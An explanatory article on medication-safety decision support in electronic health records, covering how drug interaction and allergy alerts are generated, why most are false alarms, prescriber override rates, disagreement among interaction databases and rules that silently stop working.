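# Rule-based and learned decision support for medication safety

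## How prescribing software checks an order and how prescribers respond

Decision support for medication safety is software that checks a drug order or a patient's record and advises the prescriber or pharmacist. It is usually built into the electronic health record screens where prescribers enter orders, and it warns them when an order matches a known hazard, such as two drugs that interact badly. Clinical decision support goes back more than 40 years, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some form of it. A 2009 federal law had given them incentives to install electronic records and made decision support one of the criteria for certifying those records.

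Most of this software is rule-based, meaning people wrote the conditions under which a warning appears. The rules rely on a curated, regularly updated database of drug interactions, allergy groups and dose limits, which hospitals typically license from one of a few vendors. Learned systems are newer and have their behavior fit to data. They range from statistical models of past prescribing to language models that read the patient's whole record. Much of the interest in them comes from a long-standing complaint that prescribers dismiss most rule-based warnings.

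### One order, from entry to signature

A hypothetical adult patient takes spironolactone, a diuretic that makes the kidneys retain potassium. The patient's serum potassium is nevertheless 3.1 mmol/L, below the usual lower limit of about 3.5, so the prescriber orders potassium chloride. The allergy list has one entry, "penicillin: childhood rash". The patient also needs cefazolin, a cephalosporin antibiotic chemically related to the penicillins.

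The prescriber picks potassium chloride from a list, and the software fills in a default dose, route and frequency. It then compares the order with the record. At a minimum it reads the new drug, the list of active medications and the allergy list. Depending on the installation it may also read age, weight, diagnoses and laboratory results. Four checks do most of the work:

- The interaction check pairs the new drug with each drug on the active list and looks up every pair in the database. Potassium chloride with spironolactone is a standard entry, because both raise potassium and too much of it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. An alert appears.
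- The allergy check compares the new drug with the recorded allergens and with drugs related to them. It has nothing to report on potassium chloride. When the prescriber goes on to order cefazolin, the penicillin entry sets it off.
- The duplicate check looks for another active order for the same drug or the same class of drug. It finds none for this patient, though in real records old prescriptions often stay on the active list after the patient has stopped taking them.
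- The dose check compares the amount and frequency with the limits in the database, and finds both orders within range.

*Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) lists systems that also compare drugs with laboratory values, diseases, pregnancy, age and genetic variants that change how the body handles a drug. Nearly all systems check for drug interactions, partly for reasons unrelated to the value of those checks. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) notes that the US incentive program required interaction checking even though the evidence for it was weaker than for other checks, such as adjusting doses to kidney function. Interaction checking was also simple to install because databases of interacting pairs were available.

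The prescriber then usually sees an interruptive alert, a warning that stops the order until the user responds. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes such alerts at a large hospital in Alabama, where the prescriber either agrees with the alert or overrides it, which means selecting a reason and continuing with the order. Wright and colleagues note that a "hard stop", which the user cannot bypass, is rare even for severe interactions. They also found systems in which the alert window offered no way to discontinue the older of the two interacting drugs. A prescriber who agreed with the warning and wanted to keep the new drug had to override the alert, then remember to stop the old one.

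How prescribers respond depends heavily on how forceful the alert is. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a tertiary specialty hospital whose software sorts alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders just under 1%. Compulsion explains part of this difference, so the figure for mandatory alerts is weak evidence that prescribers found them convincing.

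After the prescriber signs the order, a pharmacist reviews it before the pharmacy releases the drug, often with further alerts from the pharmacy's own software. The pharmacist can approve the order, question it or recommend a change. Pharmacists have the same complaints as prescribers. In a Japanese questionnaire study covered by Drug Topics (2026), dissatisfied pharmacists commonly cited excessive alerts and results that conflicted with clinical judgment. Wright and colleagues note that prescribers' reasons for overriding alerts rarely reach outpatient pharmacies.

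### Why a sensitive check gives mostly false alarms

A check's sensitivity is the share of real problems that it flags. Its positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that point to a real problem. A check can have very high sensitivity but a very low positive predictive value, and it nearly always does when the harm is rare.

Suppose prescribers enter 10,000 orders, of which 20 would harm the patient. The check has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 19 of the 20. It also flags 10% of the harmless orders by mistake. These numbers are made up for illustration:

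| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order would cause harm | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Order would not cause harm | 998 | 8,982 | 9,980 |
| Total | 1,017 | 8,983 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 19 divided by 1,017, or 1.9%. About 98 alerts in every 100 are false alarms, from a check that misses only one dangerous order. Writing *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the share of harmless orders flagged by mistake, and *p* for the base rate (the share of all orders that would cause harm), the general formula is:

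positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.002, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Making the check perfectly sensitive barely helps, since it adds one true alert and leaves the 998 false ones in place. Cutting the mistaken flags from 10% to 1% of harmless orders would raise the positive predictive value to 16%, and running the original check only on patients in whom the harm is ten times as common would have the same effect. Either change requires knowing more about the patient than which two drugs are on the list.

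Estimates from practice show a similar imbalance. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied electronic prescribing by 2,321 clinicians in Massachusetts over six months of 2006. An expert panel estimated how likely each common interaction alert was to prevent an adverse drug event (an injury from a drug). By the panel's estimates, it took 331 alerts to prevent one event, and a tenth of the alerts accounted for about 60% of the events prevented.

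Narrower rules do better. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes a set of 20 rules aimed at particular adverse events, most of them combining a drug with an abnormal laboratory value. Of the resulting alerts, 20.1% led to a change in treatment or extra monitoring, rising to 33.9% for drugs prescribed to patients with failing kidneys. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the Massachusetts estimate, because an intervention is a looser test than a prevented injury.

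### How often prescribers override, and the reasons they give

The most cited range of override rates, 55% to 98%, comes from *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 34 studies of interaction alerts, 22 of them from the United States. Some of that spread is an artifact of the studies themselves, which defined overrides and presented alerts differently. Half of them collected data for less than a year, and none reported which database the alerts came from. A more recent pooled analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), found an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

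Prescribers sometimes override allergy alerts even more often. Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts at the Alabama hospital in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The override rate was 97.8% for cephalosporins, the drug family that includes the invented patient's cefazolin.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a small, selective program whose alerts fire only for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The override rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. Overrides were also more common for patients who had taken such painkillers before, at 60%.

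Prescribers' recorded reasons ought to explain all this, and they do so only partly. Wright and colleagues collected the interaction alerts that 10 US sites displayed during 2016, some 3.1 million, of which prescribers overrode 91%. Between them the sites offered 177 distinct reasons for overriding. One site had three on its list and another had 100. The researchers sorted the reasons into 12 categories, and three of these covered 78% of the overrides for which a prescriber gave a reason:

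- "will monitor or take precautions" (about 796,000 overrides)
- "not clinically significant" (about 412,000)
- "benefit outweighs risk" (about 366,000)

When a prescriber chooses "will monitor", the largest category, the software records the intention but does not order a blood test. The prescriber has to order it separately. Only one of the 10 sites had built alerts that let a prescriber order the precaution directly, and only for a few interactions. For the invented patient, "will monitor" would be a sensible response to the potassium alert, since the level could overshoot once treatment starts. The override log would not show whether anyone then repeated the blood test.

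Of the 177 reasons, 89 had nothing to do with interactions (one was "Patient is NOT pregnant"), typically because a site used a single list for every kind of alert. Prescribers chose these 89 reasons almost 85,000 times. The Alabama data also contain mismatched reasons, and the most common one for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. At two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that users selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and that 68% of the reasons they typed in were nonsense characters such as "CCCC".

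### What happens when experts review the overrides

Since the recorded reasons are unreliable, researchers use reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, to compare each override with written criteria and the patient's record. The reviewers call an override appropriate if they judge that the prescriber was right to override the alert.

Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, measured how often prescribers overrode high-priority interaction alerts at an academic health center that had just installed a commercial record system. Over the year from April 2016, prescribers saw 16,011 such alerts and overrode 15,318, or 95.7%. The highest-severity alerts were for drug pairs that the center had previously designated as hard stops, and prescribers overrode 193 of these alerts, or 87.3%. The rest were for additional interactions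 that the researchers considered high-priority based on clinical experience and the literature, and prescribers overrode 95.8% of those.

The reviewers then examined all 193 highest-severity overrides and a stratified random sample of 371 others. They judged 45.4% of the combined set appropriate, including 68.7% of the sampled overrides but only 0.5% (1 of 193) of the highest-severity ones.

The 45.4% understates the share of all the overrides that were appropriate. Reviewers read every override of a highest-severity alert but only about one in 40 of the rest, so highest-severity alerts made up a third of the sample but only about 1% of all the overrides. Weighting the two groups by their true numbers puts the appropriate share near 68%, though this is approximate because the sampling within the second group was itself stratified. Most overrides of high-priority alerts at this center were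 therefore probably defensible, but nearly all overrides of the highest-severity pairs failed the reviewers' criteria.

In 423 of the 564 reviewed cases the patient received the drug, and the researchers found 29 adverse drug events among them. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones (P = .038). These rates represent about 20 and 9 events, so the estimate of a doubled risk is based on a difference of about 11 events. Prescribers who override a warning about a dangerous combination may also be treating sicker patients with fewer alternatives, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of the override from that of the illness. The result does suggest that the reviewers' judgments were related to the actual risk of harm. Still, the researchers found no injury in more than 90% of the inappropriate overrides where the patient received the drug.

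The share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely between studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which this share ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts and from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts. For alerts about kidney function, reviewers judged 12% of overrides appropriate in one set of outpatient practices and 87.5% in an intensive care unit. Reviewers within a study generally agreed with each other, so the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts, the patients and the criteria.

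### Reading a high override rate

An override rate of 90% does not prove that the alerts are worthless or that prescribers have stopped paying attention. In the table of 10,000 orders, a prescriber who heeded all 19 true alerts and dismissed all 998 false ones would have an override rate of 98.1%, while one who dismissed every alert without reading it would have a rate of 100%. These rates differ by less than two percentage points, and hospitals' override rates differ by well over that amount for unrelated reasons.

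Two studies give more direct evidence on whether prescribers override alerts carelessly. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates in practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. These providers were the most likely to be ignoring their alerts, yet 68.2% of their overrides were appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as serotonin syndrome (a toxic excess of the neurotransmitter serotonin) and sharp falls in blood pressure. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at another teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases. Prescribers accepted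 79.2% of those recommendations, so they were willing to change their decisions when a colleague raised a specific concern.

The choice of software also affects how often prescribers override alerts. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared a commercial system with the one that preceded it and found far more alerts and overrides in the commercial system. They reviewed 43 overridden alerts for contraindicated drug pairs and found no adverse drug events, but 43 cases are too few to rule out a harm that occurs a few times in a hundred.

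Alerts can do some good even when clinicians override most of them. The Massachusetts clinicians overrode about 91% of their interaction alerts, yet the expert panel estimated that the alerts prevented 402 adverse drug events, with a wide interquartile range of 133 to 846. Whether alerts measurably improve patients' outcomes is harder to establish.

Alert fatigue is the reduced attention that follows many irrelevant alerts. Almost everyone in the field believes it occurs, but very few researchers have measured it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that offered a working measure, which was the number of alerts. They argue that a high override rate is a poor substitute, because fatigue should lead prescribers to override all kinds of alert at similar rates. In one study they discuss,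 interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall, which looks more like misjudgment or poor design of one kind of alert than general fatigue. The distinction matters because reducing the number of alerts would help a tired prescriber but could remove true warnings from one who underestimates a particular risk. Ray and colleagues propose tracking the share of appropriate responses over time and treating a sustained fall from an established baseline as the sign of fatigue, but nobody has yet validated this measure.

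Override rates also don't capture dangerous orders that never raised an alert. Finding those requires test cases with known answers. Klein, Tsanas and colleagues (2025) used a tool based on such cases in English hospital trusts and found that trusts running the same prescribing system differed considerably in how well it guarded against the risks. Much of the protection seems to depend on how each trust has set up the software.

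## How interaction databases turn a pair of drugs into an alert

The interaction check looks up pairs of drugs in a table. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, note that most systems alert on the pair with little or no regard for the patient's circumstances.

### Four steps from product to pop-up

1. The software finds the active ingredient of the ordered product. A 25 mg spironolactone tablet and a 100 mg one have different codes, for instance, but the same ingredient.
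2. It finds the value sets that contain the ingredient. A value set is a list of codes that a rule treats alike, such as all potassium-sparing diuretics.
3. It searches the database for an entry that joins one of these value sets to a set containing a drug the patient already takes. The entry carries a severity level, usually with an explanation and some advice.
4. It applies the display setting that the hospital has chosen for that severity level.

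*A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to build a value set. An editor can list the codes one by one, or write a definition that a computer uses to collect them, such as "every product that contains naproxen". A definition picks up new products automatically, but it also includes products that nobody has checked.

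Hospitals have more control over severity ratings and how alerts are displayed. University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, the setting of *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, licenses a database that sorts interactions into eight severity categories. A panel of the hospital's physicians and pharmacists reviews the interactions in the top three categories and reclassifies them as "very severe", "severe" or "other". Prescribers must type a reason and enter a password to override a very severe alert. A severe alert also interrupts them but requires no reason. All other interactions, including those in the lower five categories, appear only in a ribbon that prescribers can consult.

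### Why the low potassium makes no difference

When the prescriber orders potassium chloride for the invented patient, the software traces the product to its ingredient and finds it in the set of potassium supplements. Spironolactone is in the set of potassium-sparing diuretics, along with amiloride and triamterene. The database has an entry joining the two sets, and the hospital's settings turn the severity of that entry into a pop-up. For any two products *a* and *b*, the whole procedure is

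display = *D*(*S*(*V*(*a*), *V*(*b*)))

where *V* gives the value set for a product, *S* the severity for a pair of sets, and *D* the display setting for a severity. The patient's serum potassium is not an input to any of the three functions, so it cannot change the result. A patient at 3.1 mmol/L, who needs potassium, gets the same pop-up as one at 5.9, for whom more could be fatal. The laboratory result may be in the same electronic record, but the lookup never reads it.

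*Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* describes a hospital where every combination of potassium-raising drugs once triggered a top-level alert for an absolute contraindication. By contrast, Hochheiser and colleagues give potassium with a potassium-sparing diuretic as an example of a warning that can and should depend on the patient, and they list the usual advice for the pair as "monitor" or "take note". Chou and colleagues wrote a decision tree for this pair based on the patient's serum potassium and the dose of the diuretic.

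### Value sets that are too broad

Some interactions apply to a whole class of drugs. Hochheiser and colleagues give the example of monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older group of antidepressants, all of which interact with all indirect sympathomimetics (stimulants that work by releasing the body's own noradrenaline). Other interactions apply to only part of a class. Acid-suppressing drugs, for example, interfere only with those tyrosine kinase inhibitors (a family of cancer drugs) that need stomach acid to be absorbed.

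Whether an alert should cover a whole drug class or only specific drugs often depends on how the drugs interact. When their effects add up, as with potassium and spironolactone, drugs of the same class tend to behave alike. When one drug changes how the body absorbs or clears another, the enzymes and transporters involved matter more, so drugs prescribed for the same purpose can differ. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a technical guide from a health data standards body, warns that class-based value sets are generally wrong for this second mechanism. The Leuven database has an entry of the narrower kind the guide favors, which pairs two statins, simvastatin and atorvastatin, with the macrolide antibiotics except azithromycin.

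Experts have not settled which drugs belong in these sets, even for the best-known interactions. *Meaningful Drug Interaction Alerts* (Malone, 2023) reports a comparison of the drugs that three standard references include for 15 high-priority interactions from a US government list. Each interaction has two sides, which makes 30 value sets. For 17 of them, agreement was not statistically significant. The median kappa was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sets averaged 23 drugs, of which only 3.8 were the same across the references. The only sets with perfect agreement contained one or two drugs, such as the muscle relaxant tizanidine.

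The lookup also leaves out useful detail. In the comparison, the references listed 33 factors that could reduce the risk, covering 14 of the 15 interactions. Two-thirds of these factors were properties of the order, such as dose and route, which the software already has when the prescriber places the order.

### Dose and route

A value set built from ingredients contains every form of each ingredient, including eye drops, creams and nasal sprays that barely reach the bloodstream. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases of errors this causes. One alert recommended blood-level monitoring for patients using cyclosporine eye drops. Monitoring makes sense for transplant patients who swallow the drug to prevent rejection, but the drops treat dry eyes. A second alert warned of heart rhythm problems in patients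 using antibiotic eye drops. In both cases the hospital found the error through complaints that prescribers typed in the comment box when overriding the alert, then limited the rule to forms that act on the whole body.

HL7's guide handles this with exclusion lists. For example, an editor collects every naproxen product, then subtracts the topical ones. According to the guide, failing to maintain the exclusion list only causes extra alerts, an error on the side of safety. That is true of rules that fire when a drug is present, but rules that fire when a drug is missing can fail to alert, as some of the nine cases show. Several organizations had reminders to prescribe a beta-blocker for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. Timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, counted as a beta-blocker, so the reminder did not appear for heart patients who used them.

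A duplicate check can also miss dangerous pairs if it ignores all drugs given by different routes. One organization had set up its check this way, which is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet. But the setting also suppressed the warning when a patient on an oral anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clotting) was due to get an injected one as well. Wright and colleagues recommend setting such exceptions drug by drug.

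Dose is harder to add than route because the references seldom give a usable number. Malone reports that they mentioned dose for nine of the 15 interactions but were consistent with each other for only two. Most of the advice was to raise or lower a dose in general terms. Some databases do include dose in the entry. Leuven's, for example, has an entry for warfarin-type drugs with aspirin at painkilling doses, so low-dose aspirin doesn't trigger that alert. For the potassium entry, however, a simple lookup treats small and large supplements the same.

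### Drugs that the patient no longer takes together

The Leuven software originally compared each new prescription with everything prescribed in the seven days before and after it. Two interacting drugs inside this 14-day window produced an alert even if the patient had stopped one before starting the other.

Hospitals routinely switch patients from one anticoagulant to another. A patient might get injections of low-molecular-weight heparin on Monday and Tuesday, then start rivaroxaban tablets on Wednesday. Taking both at once risks serious bleeding, but a switch without overlap is correct treatment. At one hospital, 49.8% of very severe alerts were for a newer oral anticoagulant paired with another anticoagulant. Prescribers overrode 92.2% of these alerts, most often with the reason "no concurrent therapy". Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of the overrides and found 88 in which the patient was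 taking both drugs. The physicians accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases.

Those 88 cases explain the anticoagulant alert's mixed ratings in the hospital's survey of its physicians. It received the most votes for least useful alert, 56, but 53 respondents named it among the most useful. Almost all of these alerts were false alarms, but the rare true one concerned a patient in real danger of bleeding.

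The hospital then replaced the fixed window with intervals suited to the drugs, for 27 interactions that were common or clinically important. Van De Sijpe, Walgraeve and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Tailored Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, explain that the team considered the mechanism of each interaction, how long the drugs stay in the body, whether they bind irreversibly to their target, and which drug comes first. For rivaroxaban and related drugs combined with another anticoagulant, the new intervals were:

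| Earlier drug | Alert if the other drug follows within |
|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban or a related drug | 12 hours |
| Low-molecular-weight heparin | 12 hours |
| Acenocoumarol | 2 days |
| Warfarin | 4 days |
| Phenprocoumon | 7 days |

*The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) used an interrupted time series, a design that tracks a measure repeatedly before and after a change. It sampled 100 random days between April 2021 and December 2022, half before the change and half after. Alerts fell from 9.8 per 100 prescriptions (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 11.1) to 6.3 (5.4 to 7.2), a relative reduction of 36%. With an average of 5,731 new prescriptions a day, that is about 201 fewer false alerts daily. Very severe alerts fell by more than half, and severe ones by about a fifth. The study found no loss of sensitivity with the new intervals.

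This is good evidence that a small change to the rules can remove many alerts, since the effect was large and the intervals follow from known pharmacology. However, the study had no comparison hospital and measured alerts rather than bleeding. About 360 alerts a day remained after the change.

Fixed windows can be too short as well. The references in Malone's comparison advise waiting at least 14 days after stopping a monoamine oxidase inhibitor before starting an interacting drug, so a search that goes back seven days would miss a patient who stopped ten days ago. Timing is a promising place to improve the rules because the references largely agree on it. They were consistent for eight of the ten interactions where they mentioned timing. Better timing rules would not help the invented patient, who needs potassium while taking spironolactone.

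### How far the databases disagree

Two hospitals with the same patients and software can get different alerts if they license different databases. Hochheiser and colleagues cite a study by Fung and colleagues that compared three commercial databases that together contained 8.6 million distinct drug pairs. Only 5% of the pairs appeared in all three.

A total that large includes many combinations that doctors rarely prescribe, so comparisons based on real prescriptions are more informative. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) checked 130 outpatient prescriptions from a public hospital in the United Arab Emirates against two subscription references, Micromedex and Lexicomp, and the free website Drugs.com. The patients took an average of nine drugs each. The three sources flagged 1,143 distinct pairs,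 of which 107 (9.4%) appeared in all three and 799 (69.9%) in only one. A Swiss comparison, *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, found similar overlap in a different set of three databases, with 13.2% of 2,496 interactions in all three and 63.8% in only one.

Agreement was also poor on the 107 pairs that every source flagged. Shareef and colleagues found that the three gave the same severity to only 39 of them, with a kappa of 0.16. Micromedex rated 65 of the 107 as major and Lexicomp 17. If a hospital interrupted prescribers only for major interactions, its choice between these two would change the number of interrupting pairs almost fourfold. Some of the ratings were:

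| Pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digoxin and amiodarone | Major: reduce dose | Major: modify therapy | Major: reduce dose |
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major: avoid | Minor: no action | Minor: no action |
| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major: avoid | Minor: no action | Moderate: monitor |
| Diclofenac and rivaroxaban | Major: monitor | Minor: monitor | Moderate: monitor |
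| Spironolactone and valsartan | Moderate: monitor | Major: monitor | Major: monitor closely |

The three sources rate the interaction between diclofenac and rivaroxaban at every severity level from minor to major, but all give the same advice. Severity labels have no common definition, so some of the disagreement comes from wording. The researchers also had to fit each source's wording into shared categories, which may have created or hidden differences.

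Carollo and Trifirò (2026), in *Standardizing and Comparing Management Recommendations for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, compared six interaction checkers' recommendations to prescribers, instead of their severity labels, for 218 drug pairs found in real patients. Agreement was moderate (0.44) on a four-category scale and rose to 0.72 when the categories were reduced to low priority and anything higher. These figures are Gwet's AC1, which tends to give higher values than kappa when most ratings fall into one category, so the two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, checkers seem to agree better on whether a pair deserves attention than on what to do about it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hospital still has to set the severity at which an alert interrupts clinicians.

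### Why the disagreement persists

The evidence behind most entries is weak, and Malone describes it as mostly case reports and reasoning from how the drugs work. Researchers seldom study or report the laboratory values and dose limits that a more precise rule would need.

New studies do not always settle whether to keep a warning. In theory, the steroid dexamethasone could affect how the body handles the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. Malone's team compared 172 patients who had a blood clot with 344 similar patients who did not. The odds ratio for having taken the combination was 1.15 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 4.18). This result is compatible with no effect, a large protective effect or a fourfold increase in the odds of a clot. An editor could reasonably keep or drop the warning based on these data.

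Rating an interaction takes judgment even when data are plentiful. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials, adding spironolactone to a blood pressure drug from one of two related classes, one of which includes valsartan, raised serum potassium by an average of 0.19 mmol/L. Malone takes this as evidence of little risk. But Lexicomp rates spironolactone with valsartan as a major interaction and calls the evidence excellent, while Micromedex rates it moderate, with fair evidence. A small average rise can include dangerous rises in a few patients, typically because their kidneys are failing. An editor thinking of those patients will rate the interaction as more severe than one thinking of the typical patient, and a single severity level per pair cannot reflect both views.

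Hochheiser and colleagues add that the experts who write entries weigh evidence by their own methods, and that there is no widely accepted standard for what an entry should contain. They propose a standard with ten items, including the factors that modify the risk, how often patients are exposed to the pair, and how often exposed patients are harmed.

Fear of liability pushes vendors to include too many warnings in their databases. Malone says it is one reason vendors of drug databases and record systems have largely failed to offer more selective alerts, along with competing customer demands and old software that is hard to adapt. He presents no measurements of this. If a vendor removes a warning and a patient is injured, a lawyer can point to the missing entry. An unnecessary warning takes a few seconds from each of thousands of prescribers, who won't sue over it. Liability explains why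 weak entries stay in a database better than it explains why databases differ, since vendors who all feared missing a warning would likely copy each other's entries. The differences probably owe more to thin evidence and the lack of a shared method.

### Rules that stop working without anyone noticing

In November 2009 the internal code for amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, changed from 40 to 7099 in the outpatient record system of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone often disturbs the thyroid, so the system reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent test. Nobody updated the reminder, so it still checked for code 40.

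Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe how one of them discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear as he demonstrated it on test patients. Existing patients had kept the old code, so the number of reminders had declined slowly as new patients replaced them, with no sudden drop to attract attention. From the trend before and after the fault, the researchers estimated that 9,774 reminders, or 29% of those expected, had not appeared. The hospital fixed the rule the day after the demonstration.

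The team then plotted the daily count of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had not fired for 850 days. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on sex and smoking status, without filling in any values, so no child could meet them. The hospital's log of rule changes had no record of the edit, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

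People notice faults that create extra alerts much sooner. At the same hospital, an outside drug classification service stopped listing any drugs in the antiplatelet classes (aspirin and similar drugs) after a server restart. The system then prompted doctors to start an antiplatelet drug in heart patients already taking one. Users complained almost immediately, and the fault lasted 19 days.

A change in the drug market can also break a rule whose code has not changed. One organization studied by Wright, Nelson and colleagues had a reminder to offer treatment to smokers who were not receiving any. The reminder's list of smoking treatments included varenicline, then sold only as a tablet. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, it joined the list automatically, and smokers who used the spray stopped triggering the reminder. One of the researchers discovered the error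 after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

Such faults are probably common, though nobody has a reliable rate. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, but those who had experienced one may have been more likely to answer. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found the same patterns recurring across organizations and record systems, including changes to codes and software upgrades. Most of the documented cases involve reminders rather than interaction alerts, but interaction checks depend on the same kinds of codes and lists. If potassium chloride got a new code that was never added to its value set, the invented patient's alert would disappear.

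### What a fixed lookup does well

A lookup returns the same result every time for the same drugs, dates and settings, so testers can check it exhaustively. Chou and colleagues ran their interaction rules on hospital data, wrote separate database queries to do the same job, and refined the rules until the daily alert counts from both matched.

People can also inspect and repair a lookup. The amiodarone fault went unnoticed for more than three years, but once someone looked, the cause was a single outdated number. The Leuven team could change the intervals for 27 interactions without changing any other entry.

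Pairwise lookup is also fast. When a patient on nine drugs is prescribed a tenth, the computer makes nine lookups, with no delay that the prescriber would notice. Even checking all ten drugs against each other requires only 45 lookups.

Perhaps the greatest strength of interaction databases is that they cover rare combinations. An editor can add an entry from a known mechanism or a handful of case reports before any patient at the hospital has received the pair. At Leuven, 64 pairs set off very severe alerts, and 41 of them did so no more than 100 times each in two years, during which prescribers wrote 4.2 million prescriptions. Few doctors would see such a pair often enough to remember it. One of the less common pairs, with 280 alerts, was valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, with carbapenem antibiotics, which can lower the level of valproic acid in the blood and bring back seizures. When pharmacists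 reviewed overrides of that alert, they recommended a change in 10 of 63 cases (15.9%), compared with 1.1% for the anticoagulant pairs that made up half of all alerts.

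## How allergy records and cross-reactivity rules produce alerts

The allergy check is also a lookup, but it uses an entry on the patient's allergy list instead of a second drug order. That entry is much less reliable than an order because it usually depends on what the patient remembers, sometimes from decades ago. The rules then extend the entry to related drugs to account for cross-reactivity, in which a person allergic to one drug also reacts to a chemically similar one.

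### Three levels of matching

Slight, Beeler and colleagues (2016), in *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts*, describe how the software at Brigham and Women's Hospital and 36 primary care practices sorted its matches. If the allergy list contains "penicillin", then:

- An order for penicillin is a definite match, because the drug and the allergen are the same.
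- An order for amoxicillin is a probable match, because amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin group.
- An order for cephalexin is a possible match. Cephalexin is a cephalosporin, and the database links the cephalosporins to the penicillins as likely to cross-react.

The invented patient's cefazolin is a possible match. The Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied uses the same three levels with a different commercial database. Of its allergy alerts in 2023, 9.7% were definite matches, 65.8% probable and 24.5% possible. About nine in ten alerts concerned a drug other than the one on the patient's list, so the check's accuracy depends heavily on the class rules. Slight and colleagues note that the Boston organization had revised its interaction rules over time but had never revised its allergy rules to reduce false alarms.

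### What an allergy entry leaves out

A doctor deciding whether the invented patient can have cefazolin would want to know what the rash looked like, how soon it appeared, how long ago that was, and whether the patient has taken a related drug since. Bugs & Drugs' *Management of ß-Lactam Allergy*, a prescribing guide, lists similar questions and adds one about other medicines the patient was taking at the time. The entry "penicillin: childhood rash" gives very little of this information and doesn't specify which penicillin the child took. The basic match uses only the allergen's name, so it ignores the few details the entry does contain.

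Allergy lists include three kinds of reaction. Immediate allergies involve IgE antibodies and can cause hives, swelling or anaphylaxis, a sudden and potentially fatal collapse. Delayed allergies involve immune cells called T cells and usually cause a rash days later, though a few are severe. Intolerances, such as nausea, don't involve the immune system, but the allergy list is a convenient place to record them because an entry will warn the next prescriber who orders the drug. The Boston software alerted on any documented "allergy or intolerance".

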